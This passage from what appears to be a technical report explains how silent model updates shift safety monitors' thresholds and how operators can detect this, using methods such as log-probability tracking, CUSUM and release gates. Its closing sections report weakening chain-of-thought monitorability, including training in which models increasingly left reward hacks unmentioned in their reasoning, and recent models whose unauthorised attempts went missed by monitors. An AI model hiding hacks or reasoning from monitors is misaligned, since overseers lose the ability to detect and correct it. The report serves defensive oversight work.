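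Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but a hosting company can still change what it serves under the model's name. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, but the detection rule was strict, so the study probably missed small changes more often than it raised false alarms.

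A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate of about 2.4 lasting changes per endpoint-year. It tracked 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected such changes on eight of them. The study used cheap endpoints, whose hosts may have more reason to cut costs. Together AI confirmed one of the eight changes, the redirected Mistral model, in its public changelog, so that change was silent only to customers who relied on the model's name and didn't read the changelog.

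### What providers disclose

Complete changelogs would tell users when a model had changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document which names an operator can pin, and only two list the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Eight keep a changelog. By the paper's tally, three of these document changes in the behaviour of existing models (one sentence in the text gives four), and two flag safety-relevant changes.

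None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, and all nine lack a way for outsiders to verify that the model served is the one described in the company's safety report. One rater did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so they can't be used to count undisclosed updates.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed version by a hash, a short code computed from its content, so a customer can confirm later that the version has not changed. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts in the sample that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

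Most operators will have to test for silent model changes themselves, and their contracts may limit this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products.

### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities, called log probabilities. They vary a little between identical requests, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues use a statistical test instead:

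1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Collect ten such responses from the earlier period and ten from the later one.
3. If a token is missing from a response's top list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and compute the mean absolute difference between the two periods.

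With K tokens, and averages aᵢ before and bᵢ after, the result is

S = (1/K) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Suppose only two tokens appear, and their averages move from −0.50 and −1.20 to −0.56 and −1.10. Then S = (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. To test whether 0.08 is unusual, the operator repeatedly shuffles the twenty responses into two random groups of ten and recomputes S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed.

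Repeating the test every hour at a significance level of 1% would trigger about 88 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint. For their live tracking, the researchers therefore compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly responses and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With this rule, a change takes up to a day to show its full effect.

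The method's main limit is that few endpoints return log probabilities. Only 23% did among the 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Providers can also obstruct the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Border inputs

A border input is a prompt for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. Users can find one from the model's output alone, without log probabilities. At temperature 0 a model should always choose its top token, but on a border input tiny rounding differences determine which token it picks, so the answer varies between requests. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie and make the model give the same answer every time.

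The mathematics explains why low temperatures make the test so sensitive. If the two tokens' raw scores differ by Δ and the temperature is τ, the model picks the first token with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

With an exact tie, p is 50%. If τ is 0.001 and an update changes Δ from 0 to 0.01, p jumps to 99.995%. For an ordinary prompt, where Δ might be 1, the same update leaves p at practically 100%, so nobody could notice the change from the output.

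Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three new samples per prompt and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference. A single prompt isn't enough, because one with two equally likely answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. The chance that five such prompts all do so is about one in a thousand.

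The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The search failed outright on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first output token.

### Comparing samples of outputs

The older approach is to collect longer outputs and compare them. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they compared the two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

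D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of texts in each sample that score x or less. If 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones score below some sentiment value, D is at least 0.15. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so one option is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, a 5% level becomes 0.25% for each. The experiments mostly compared OpenAI models that the company has since withdrawn, and telling those apart is easier than detecting a small update.

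Other methods of this type compare the wording of short answers, or the share of exam questions the model gets right. Chauvin and colleagues tested both against their own methods on open-weight models they had altered by known amounts. In the table, AUROC is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher test result than comparing the original with itself. Costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices.

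| Method | Access needed | AUROC | Cost per year | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities of one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 | One request an hour |
| Border inputs | One output token at temperature 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 | Fifteen requests an hour |
| Algebra exam questions | Short answers | 0.878 | $332 | One answer to each of 100 questions an hour |
| Wording of answers | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 | One answer to each of 25 prompts an hour |

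The row on border inputs comes from the later study, which used more models and some smaller alterations, so its AUROC isn't strictly comparable with the others. The costs aren't quite comparable either, because the $2.20 covers a complete check every hour, while the $0.14 covers only one request an hour. A log-probability test needs ten new requests, so running it hourly would cost about $1.40 a year. An operator who has one of the cheap methods available has no financial reason to skip the test.

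### An alarm is not a verdict on the threshold

These methods detect that something has changed, but not whether the monitor's scores have moved. In the laboratory, log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It can also react to new hardware, which hardly affected the probe in Shire and Kim's control run. One change detected at Chutes was probably only a superficial edit to the tokenizer, since the probabilities stayed the same. After an alarm, the operator should therefore run a set of harmless tasks through the endpoint and score the results with the monitor before changing the threshold.

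The absence of an alarm does not prove safety either. A one-letter prompt would not have triggered Fable 5's safeguards, so neither cheap method would have revealed that the provider was rerouting requests about cybersecurity. A test through the API would also have missed the changes to Claude Code's defaults. An update that only shortens a model's reasoning might leave the first token unchanged while giving a chain-of-thought monitor less to read.

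LoRA fine-tuning was also the hardest kind of change for every method to detect, and Shire and Kim's safety fine-tunes show that it can push a threshold far off target. But the LoRA updates in the detection benchmark were extremely small, so a provider's real updates would probably be easier to detect.

If the prompts resemble the operator's real tasks, longer outputs also let the operator check directly whether the threshold still holds, by running the monitor on those same outputs. The AUROC figures don't reflect this advantage.

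### What a two-week delay costs

Suppose a service produces 100,000 harmless and 10 harmful transcripts a day, and the operator notices a silent update after 14 days.

If the update raises the FPR from 1% to 3.4%, daily false alarms go from 1,000 to about 3,400. Over the two weeks, reviewers receive about 33,600 extra flags, which take 2,800 hours to review at five minutes each. Reviewers would complain or fall behind well before the 14 days were up, so this kind of delay tends to be short.

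If the update instead lowers the TPR from 57% to 37%, the monitor catches about 52 of the 140 harmful transcripts, down from 80. The monitor misses 28 more cases because of the delay, and reviewers have no reason to complain. Detecting the change within a day would reduce the additional misses to two.

This monitor catches 57% of harmful transcripts, so it already misses about 1,570 of the 3,650 in a year. Taking two weeks to notice an update adds less than 2% to those misses, while an update that goes unnoticed all year adds 730. Making sure that somebody notices matters much more than cutting the delay from two weeks to one day, unless a single missed case could be catastrophic or the new model misbehaves more often than the old one.

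### Release gates

A release gate avoids the delay by keeping a new model out of use until it passes the operator's tests. In the gate that Chishti and colleagues propose, the operator writes measurable requirements for the model, then groups the tests by type of risk so that a good average can't hide a failure in one area. The gate blocks the update if any group's results miss that group's limit. After a block, someone has to adapt the prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

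For a monitor, the written requirements would be a range for the FPR on harmless tasks and a minimum TPR for each important kind of harm. An update that fails only the FPR requirement may just need a new threshold. If no threshold satisfies both requirements, the operator should keep the old model in use while improving the monitor.

Chishti and colleagues tested their approach by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and running each three to five times. Failures varied by category. Database and authentication code gave stable results, while structured data often failed. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they think may indicate a silent change. With so few runs, random variation could explain the failure just as well. They acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs a reliable gate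 needs.

Suppose a gate checks the monitor's false-positive rate (FPR) by running 100 harmless tasks, and blocks the update if the monitor flags three or more. If the true FPR is still 1%, the gate wrongly blocks the update about 8% of the time. If the FPR has risen to 3.4%, the gate lets the update through about a third of the time. With 1,000 independent tasks and a limit of 20 flags, each error happens less than 1% of the time.

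A gate works only if the old model remains available while the tests run. With a pinned snapshot, the operator has time to test the successor if testing starts well before the snapshot's retirement date. With an alias, the new model may already be answering users when the tests begin. An operator who has to use an alias can run the tests on a schedule and after every alarm, and keep a second, already calibrated endpoint ready to take over the traffic if the tests fail.

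## Can a monitor's own scores show that its threshold is out of date?

A monitor scores every transcript, so its operator continually gets evidence about whether the threshold is out of date. If the monitor normally flags 1% of transcripts and starts flagging 3%, something has changed, but the cause may be the users rather than the model. In that case, a new threshold would be the wrong response.

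Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a general framework for watching a deployed model. The operator chooses a score to follow, records how it behaves in a normal period, and raises an alarm at time

τ = min{t : Wₜ > b},

where Wₜ is a statistic computed from the scores up to time t, and b is the alarm level. (An alarm concerns the whole monitor, while a flag concerns one transcript.) A lower alarm level detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Xie's article is a discussion without experiments. It lists many possible causes of an alarm, including new users, new documents or tools, and model updates. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts silent provider updates and changes in users' inputs in the same class of failure, because neither produces an error message.

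### Why live flags are ambiguous

A monitor's live flag rate depends on its error rates and on how much of the traffic is harmful. Shire and Kim point out that an operator who sees only the flag rate can't tell a change in the false positive rate from a change in the share of harmful traffic.

With 0.1% harmful traffic, the example monitor from the first section flags 1.06% of transcripts. If the harmful share rises to 2%, it flags 2.1%, although its threshold is as good as before. The flag rate would also rise to 2.1% if the harmful share stayed at 0.1% but a new model's transcripts scored 0.28 higher. The two changes can also cancel out. If the new model's transcripts score 0.5 lower and the harmful share rises to 2.2%, the monitor still flags 1.06% of traffic, but it now misses 63% of the harmful transcripts.

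Reviewers can often tell which cause is responsible by reading the flagged transcripts. If harmful requests caused the rise to 2.1%, more than half of the flags are correct. If a change in the model's scores caused it, only about 3% are. The operator has to compare this share with its normal level, because a fixed limit can mislead. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a detector may be miscalibrated if reviewers overturn more than 30% of its flags. But reviewers would overturn about 95% of the example monitor's flags even at the correct threshold, because harmful transcripts are so rare.

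Operators can also use labels to trigger a formal alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from another model to track a deployed model's error rate. In a test on question answering, the method kept the false-alarm rate below its 15% target. The test introduced harder questions at step 200, and with one of the labelling models the alarm came at about step 500 on average. The alarm went off even though the deployed model had not changed, so an operator who gets one still has to find out whether the model or the traffic is responsible.

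### Rerunning a fixed set of tasks

An operator can keep changes in user traffic from affecting the comparison by rerunning the same harmless tasks on a schedule. If the model hasn't changed, a probe that scores prompts gives each stored prompt almost exactly the same score every time, so one rerun is enough to reveal a change. A chain-of-thought or output monitor needs more runs, because the model writes something different each time.

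The operator should therefore do a few reruns on the unchanged model to see how much the results vary by chance. Mohammad and colleagues studied detectors of unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Random seeds accounted for more than 80% of the instability in these detectors' verdicts, and changes in the data accounted for the rest.

An unchanged total can also hide changes in individual verdicts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes:

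D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is version t's outcome for request x. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 tasks both before and after an update, but only four of the tasks are the same. The flag rate is still 1%, but D is 1.2%, because twelve verdicts have changed. *RADE* treats such changes as a list of requests to inspect, since some may be improvements.

A fixed set of inputs gradually becomes less like the operator's real traffic, and it can't reveal a change that affects only topics it leaves out. *RADE* recommends also testing every update on a second, fresh set. Live scores can reveal some of what the fixed set misses, so it makes sense to use both.

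| | Live flag rate steady | Live flag rate moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed tasks steady** | No sign of a change, though the TPR may still have fallen | The traffic has probably changed, or the model has changed on topics outside the set |
| **Fixed tasks move** | The model has changed, and a change in traffic may be hiding it | The model has changed, and the traffic may have changed too |

"Model" here includes the software around the weights. The operator can narrow down the cause by testing the API itself, for example with the log-probability tracking that Chauvin and colleagues ran on 189 endpoints.

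### Comparing two sets of scores

An operator can compare a monitor's scores from before and after a suspected change using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With n scores in each sample, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 · √(2/n), which is 0.061 when n is 1,000.

According to the reference article *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, the test is sensitive to differences in both the location and the shape of distributions. This helps it detect changes in a monitor's scores, but it can also flag changes that may not require a new threshold. If all harmless scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.08, and the test will usually detect the change. But the example monitor's FPR rises only from 1% to 1.7%, which many operators could tolerate.

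The test can also miss a serious change near the threshold. Suppose the scores of 3% of harmless transcripts rise from just below the threshold to just above it. The FPR rises from 1% to 4%, but the gap between the distributions is only 0.03, well below the 0.061 needed to detect a change.

The test also assumes continuous scores, but a language-model monitor may repeat a few round numbers. StatsRef's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* adds that the two samples must be independent. Two scores for the same stored prompt aren't independent, so the usual significance level is only a rough guide when prompts are rerun.

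### A running sum of flags

The KS test compares two fixed samples, but an operator who doesn't know when a change might happen needs a test that can run continuously. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total that rises when recent results look more like a changed process than a normal one.

Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use it to watch for rising rates of complications in hospitals. The same calculation works for a monitor if a flag takes the place of a complication. The sum starts at 0, and after each transcript it becomes

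Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ).

If p₀ is the normal flag rate and p₁ is the rate the operator wants to detect, the weight wₜ is log(p₁/p₀) for a flagged transcript and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for an unflagged one. If the normal rate is 1% and the operator wants to detect a doubling to 2%, each flagged transcript adds 0.693 to the sum and each unflagged transcript subtracts 0.010. The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches 5.

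About 68 unflagged transcripts cancel what one flag adds to the sum. At a flag rate of 1%, flags are 100 transcripts apart on average, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 2%, they are 50 apart, and the sum climbs.

To detect a halving of the flag rate to 0.5%, the operator runs a second sum in which each flag subtracts 0.693 and each non-flag adds 0.005. In medicine, *Severe head injury in children* likewise tests for both a doubling and a halving of the odds of death in intensive care, with an alarm level of 4.6.

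The average time to an alarm is roughly the alarm level divided by the average gain per transcript. After a true doubling, the average gain is

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.010 ≈ 0.0039,

so the sum takes about 5/0.0039, or 1,300 transcripts, to reach 5. The table applies the same calculation to a halving and to the largest rise and fall that Shire and Kim measured, treating all traffic as harmless.

| Flag rate after the change (normal rate 1%) | Average gain per transcript | Transcripts until the alarm |
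|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | about 1,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.0015 | about 3,200 |
| 15% | 0.096 | about 50 |
| 0.055% | 0.0047 | about 1,100 |

Failing open takes longer to detect because flags are already rare, so a transcript without one is weak evidence. Even if the monitor stopped flagging altogether, the sum would take 993 transcripts to reach 5. Stricter targets make both kinds of change slower to detect. With a normal flag rate of 0.1%, detecting a doubling takes about 13,000 transcripts and detecting a halving takes about 33,000.

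These figures are approximate. They ignore the floor at zero, which shortens the wait, and they assume the sum lands exactly on 5, when a flag can carry it past. A fuller calculation gives about 1,100 transcripts for the doubling and 2,700 for the halving.

The average gain per transcript is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The proof applies only if the operator knows both distributions exactly.

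### Using scores instead of flags

A CUSUM on a monitor's scores detects a shift much faster than a CUSUM on its flags, because a flag records only which side of the threshold a score is on. If the example monitor's scores rise by 0.5, the CUSUM on flags takes about 370 transcripts to reach 5, while the CUSUM on scores takes about 40. If the scores fall by 0.5, the figures are about 1,500 and 40, so the CUSUM on scores detects a monitor failing open as quickly as one failing closed.

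That speed depends on modeling the scores correctly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where in a text a language model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions took 41 tokens, and a version that learned its statistic from data took 11 to 13 on the cases it caught.

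Like the KS test, a CUSUM on scores can react to changes that barely affect the threshold. Tracking flags detects changes more slowly but directly measures the rate the operator cares about.

### False alarms and the alarm level

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of eʰ observations on the average time to a false alarm, where h is the alarm level. At a level of 5, the bound is 148 transcripts, which is very loose here. If flags are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 1%, the doubling test raises a false alarm about once in 60,000 transcripts and the halving test about once in 90,000.

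On a service with 100,000 transcripts a day, the two tests together would still raise nearly three false alarms a day. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 10 doubles the detection times, to about 2,600 transcripts for a doubling and 6,500 for a halving, but the doubling test then raises a false alarm about once in nine million transcripts, which is once in three months at this volume. The extra delay is less than an hour, so the higher level is clearly better. A service with 1,000 transcripts a day might prefer 5, since the higher level would delay the detection of a halving by more than three days.

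*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* proves that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when false alarms are rare, so the average time is a reasonable summary of the risk. For example, if the average is 60,000 transcripts, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 is about 15%.

Real flags can come in clusters. Eight flags in quick succession are enough to bring the sum to 5, and one user who sends a series of similar requests can produce them. The assumed normal rate may also be wrong. If the true FPR is above about 1.44%, the sum for a doubling drifts upwards even when nothing has changed. When an operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR exceeds that level about 9% of the time. The operator should therefore measure the normal rate on separate transcripts before starting the sum.

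Hubig and colleagues recommend setting the alarm level by simulation. The operator generates many sequences of normal results, computes the CUSUM for each, and records its highest value. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over a sequence of that length, the operator sets the alarm level at the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. Resampling real stretches of traffic instead of generating independent flags would capture some of the clustering. With few observations, no alarm level works well. In Hubig and colleagues' simulations, which covered at most 105 patients per hospital and indicator, most charts had little power to detect worse care.

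A threshold chosen on one model or dataset may not suit another. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a small model for signs of repetition while it solved mathematics problems. They set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy solutions would trigger an alarm, which gave 11.4 on one set of problems and 47.7 on a harder set. The lower threshold is based on only three alarms in 62 solutions, so its true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 13.5%, but a fourfold difference is still a good reason to recalibrate. The monitor also has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, because it scores overlapping passages of text.

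The problem also appears between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift in GPT-4o-mini's conversations and applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift. So an operator who replaces the monitored model may have to recalibrate the drift alarm as well as the monitor.

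### Which checks find a bad threshold?

Shire and Kim compared several checks that an operator could run on a prompt probe after an update. They used 156 cells, each a probe at one layer of a model in the first phase of their experiment. They counted a cell as damaged if its frozen threshold had failed closed or open. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

Their estimated-rate check uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless prompts' scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one, the estimated change in the FPR at threshold T is

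G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 2.326, the mean rises from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1. The new tail starts at (2.326 − 0.3)/1.1 = 1.84, so G is 0.033/0.010, or about 3.3. The two-moment model from the earlier section on frozen thresholds uses the same four numbers, but it transforms the actual scores instead of assuming a normal distribution.

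| Check | Damaged cells found | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule: a fall of 0.05 or more, or a final value below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting flags on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| KS test on the stored prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The KS test found the most damaged cells, but it also raised alarms on nearly half of the undamaged ones. These false alarms matter more when damaging updates are rarer than in the experiment. If one update in ten were damaging, about half of the estimated-rate check's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% of the KS test's.

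Average thresholded confidence, a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels, found only 47.9% of the damaged cells. But it ranked the cells slightly better than the estimated-rate check did, so a different cut-off might have made it competitive.

The estimated-rate check did no better overall than counting flags. It helps when the set of stored prompts is small and only a few cross the threshold. With 200 prompts, for example, it ranked the cells better than counting did. Its weakness is that it assumes a normal distribution, and in eight of nine cases the highest scores were more spread out than that. Counting is safer for a language-model monitor that gives a few repeated scores.

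The overall rates also hide differences between updates. For Qwen2.5, the estimated-rate check found, on average, only about one of the three damaged layers. At the layers where the nine probes ranked prompts best, it found 86% of the damage. All these results come from probes that read prompts, and nobody has run the same comparison for chain-of-thought monitors.

### What an AUROC alert can detect

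Mohammad and colleagues advise operators to measure a detector's AUROC on a held-out test set every week and raise an alert if it falls by more than 0.05. Shire and Kim's nearly identical rule flagged only two of the 156 cells.

The advice makes sense for detecting when a monitor no longer separates harmful from harmless transcripts. When Mohammad and colleagues moved existing detectors to new subjects, models or languages, AUROC fell by at least 0.15, a drop their AUROC alert would easily catch. Counting flags can detect a different problem, a threshold in the wrong place, so an operator needs both checks.

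Smaller losses can also go unnoticed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that compares an AI agent's runs with a set of trusted ones. After the agent's temperature setting changed, the detector's AUROC with the old trusted runs fell from 0.818 to 0.793. New trusted runs raised it to 0.814. Recalibration evidently helped, but a fall of 0.025 is only half of what would trigger the alert.

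Alerting on smaller falls in AUROC would cause more false alarms. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless transcripts, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the operator scores new transcripts every week, AUROC will fall by at least 0.05 by chance about three times a year.

Neither AUROC nor a count of harmless flags measures the TPR at the threshold. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an update designed to reduce detection of one category of harm triggered neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check, but a stored set of labelled harmful prompts revealed the loss. A scheduled rerun should therefore include harmful tasks for each important category.

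### From an alarm to a new threshold

Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback and the suspension of a feature as possible responses to an alarm. Operators should take measurements before changing the threshold. Shire and Kim advise them to score stored harmless prompts on the updated model and measure the false positive rate at the target rate in use, because a threshold that holds at 5% may fail at 1%. A monitor that reads text needs fresh transcripts instead.

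If the measured FPR is within its limits, the operator should keep the threshold and look for a change in the traffic. Raising the threshold during a wave of harmful requests would reduce flags when the monitor was most useful. If the FPR is outside its limits, the operator can set a new threshold on the harmless transcripts, remeasure the FPR and TPR on separate transcripts, and recalibrate the alarm. Hubig and colleagues likewise recommend investigating the process before resetting the sum to zero.

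Severe cases may need a temporary response while the measurements run. If a monitor that automatically blocks answers suddenly flags 15% of traffic, it could send the flagged answers to reviewers instead of blocking them. If the monitor has almost stopped flagging, reviewers could read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

The transcripts that set off the alarm are a poor basis for the new threshold. A CUSUM reaches its alarm level after an unusually dense run of flags, so the flag rate in that run tends to overstate the true rate. A run of eight flags in 60 transcripts, a rate of 13%, can occur by chance when the true rate is 2%. Measuring how far the rate has moved requires a fresh sample.

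## What can a new threshold not repair?

Re-setting a threshold works when an update has moved a monitor's scores but left harmful transcripts as easy to tell from harmless ones as before. If the scores of the two groups now overlap more, the operator has to accept fewer detections or more false alarms, wherever the threshold is set. A new threshold is also little use if the new model misbehaves in a way the monitor doesn't recognise.

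### Moved scores and lost signal

The example monitor from the first section scores harmful transcripts 2.5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. The table shows how three updates would affect it.

| Update | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | TPR after re-setting to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.24% | 37% | 57% |
| The gap narrows to 1.5, harmless scores unchanged | 1% | 20% | 20% |
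| The gap narrows to 1.5, harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 37% | 20% |

If the gap between the two means is d standard deviations, the TPR at a 1% FPR is

TPR = Q(2.326 − d),

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution above z. Only the gap matters. When all scores fall together, the gap is still 2.5, so a new threshold restores the full 57%. With a gap of 1.5, the operator can catch 57% again only by lowering the threshold to about 1.33. The FPR is then 9.2%, which means about 9,200 false alarms among 99,900 harmless transcripts.

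The third update is the easiest to misread. False alarms more than triple, and the operator resets the threshold, which returns the FPR to 1%. Every check on harmless transcripts then looks right, but the monitor catches 20% of harmful ones, down from 57% before the update.

Varshney (2026) tested the same distinction on constructed scores in *Cosine similarity is not evidence*. According to Shire and Kim, refitting the threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost when all the scores moved, but less than half of that lost when the signal weakened. The example monitor behaves similarly. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, its most accurate threshold is 1.25, halfway between the means, and 89% of its verdicts are correct. If the harmful mean falls to 1.5, accuracy at that threshold drops to 75%. The best new threshold, 0.75, raises accuracy to 77%, which recovers less than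 a fifth of the loss.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help either. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, proves this for any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order. A threshold on the new scale flags exactly the same cases as some threshold on the old one, so the TPR and FPR stay the same, and so does their ratio, called the likelihood ratio. That ratio determines how far a flag should raise suspicion:

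odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × TPR/FPR.

At a 1% FPR, the example monitor's likelihood ratio is 57 with the original gap and 20 with the narrower one. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the share of flags that are correct falls from 5.4% to 2.0%.

When a monitor has lost signal, the operator has to improve it or give it something more informative to read. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought outperformed those that read only actions, so giving an output monitor the model's reasoning as well can help. But this only works if the model still writes its reasoning down.

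### What newer models can do without writing it down

OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle used two proxies for monitorability and found different causes for changes in each. The first, how much a model can do without written reasoning, was higher when the base model had lower perplexity and after some changes in architecture. The second, a model's control over its chain of thought, could increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and with training on text written by models.

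Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction usually makes a model more capable. A plausible reason why it also reduces the need for written reasoning is that good prediction often requires unwritten work. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, a model has to arrive at 408 without writing any steps.

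In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. draganover also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times, and argues that such architectural changes can increase this ability further.

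AISI's tests suggest that the change with Astra was large. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that AISI had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and rated the problems by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

A chain-of-thought monitor is sure to see the reasoning behind a task only if the model needs to write that reasoning to do the task. For competition mathematics problems, the limit on what a model can do without writing its reasoning rose from about 6 minutes to about 40 with a single model. These times are estimates, and planning a harmful action may not resemble competition mathematics. A model that can skip writing its reasoning may still write it. But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is substantially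 less monitorable, which suggests that the change affects monitoring in practice.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map ways oversight might deteriorate. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated. In one simulated test, a monitor that read only actions missed a larger share of recent models' unauthorised attempts than of earlier models'. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

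Training can remove the signal a monitor relies on. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes an experiment on a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The training process had access to the model's reasoning and could reward it. The researchers looked for reward hacking, or earning credit by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

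Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor flags 90% of the hacks that the model mentions, but only 1% of unmentioned hacks and 1% of harmless transcripts. Its TPR would fall from 80% to 58% over that training run. A lower threshold would catch more of the unmentioned hacks only by flagging the same share of harmless transcripts. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions also became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by as much, the monitor would miss 53 hacks for every 20 it had missed at the start.

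### Evidence that models control their reasoning poorly

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reached a more reassuring conclusion. OpenAI built more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The 13 models it tested followed the instruction 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail.

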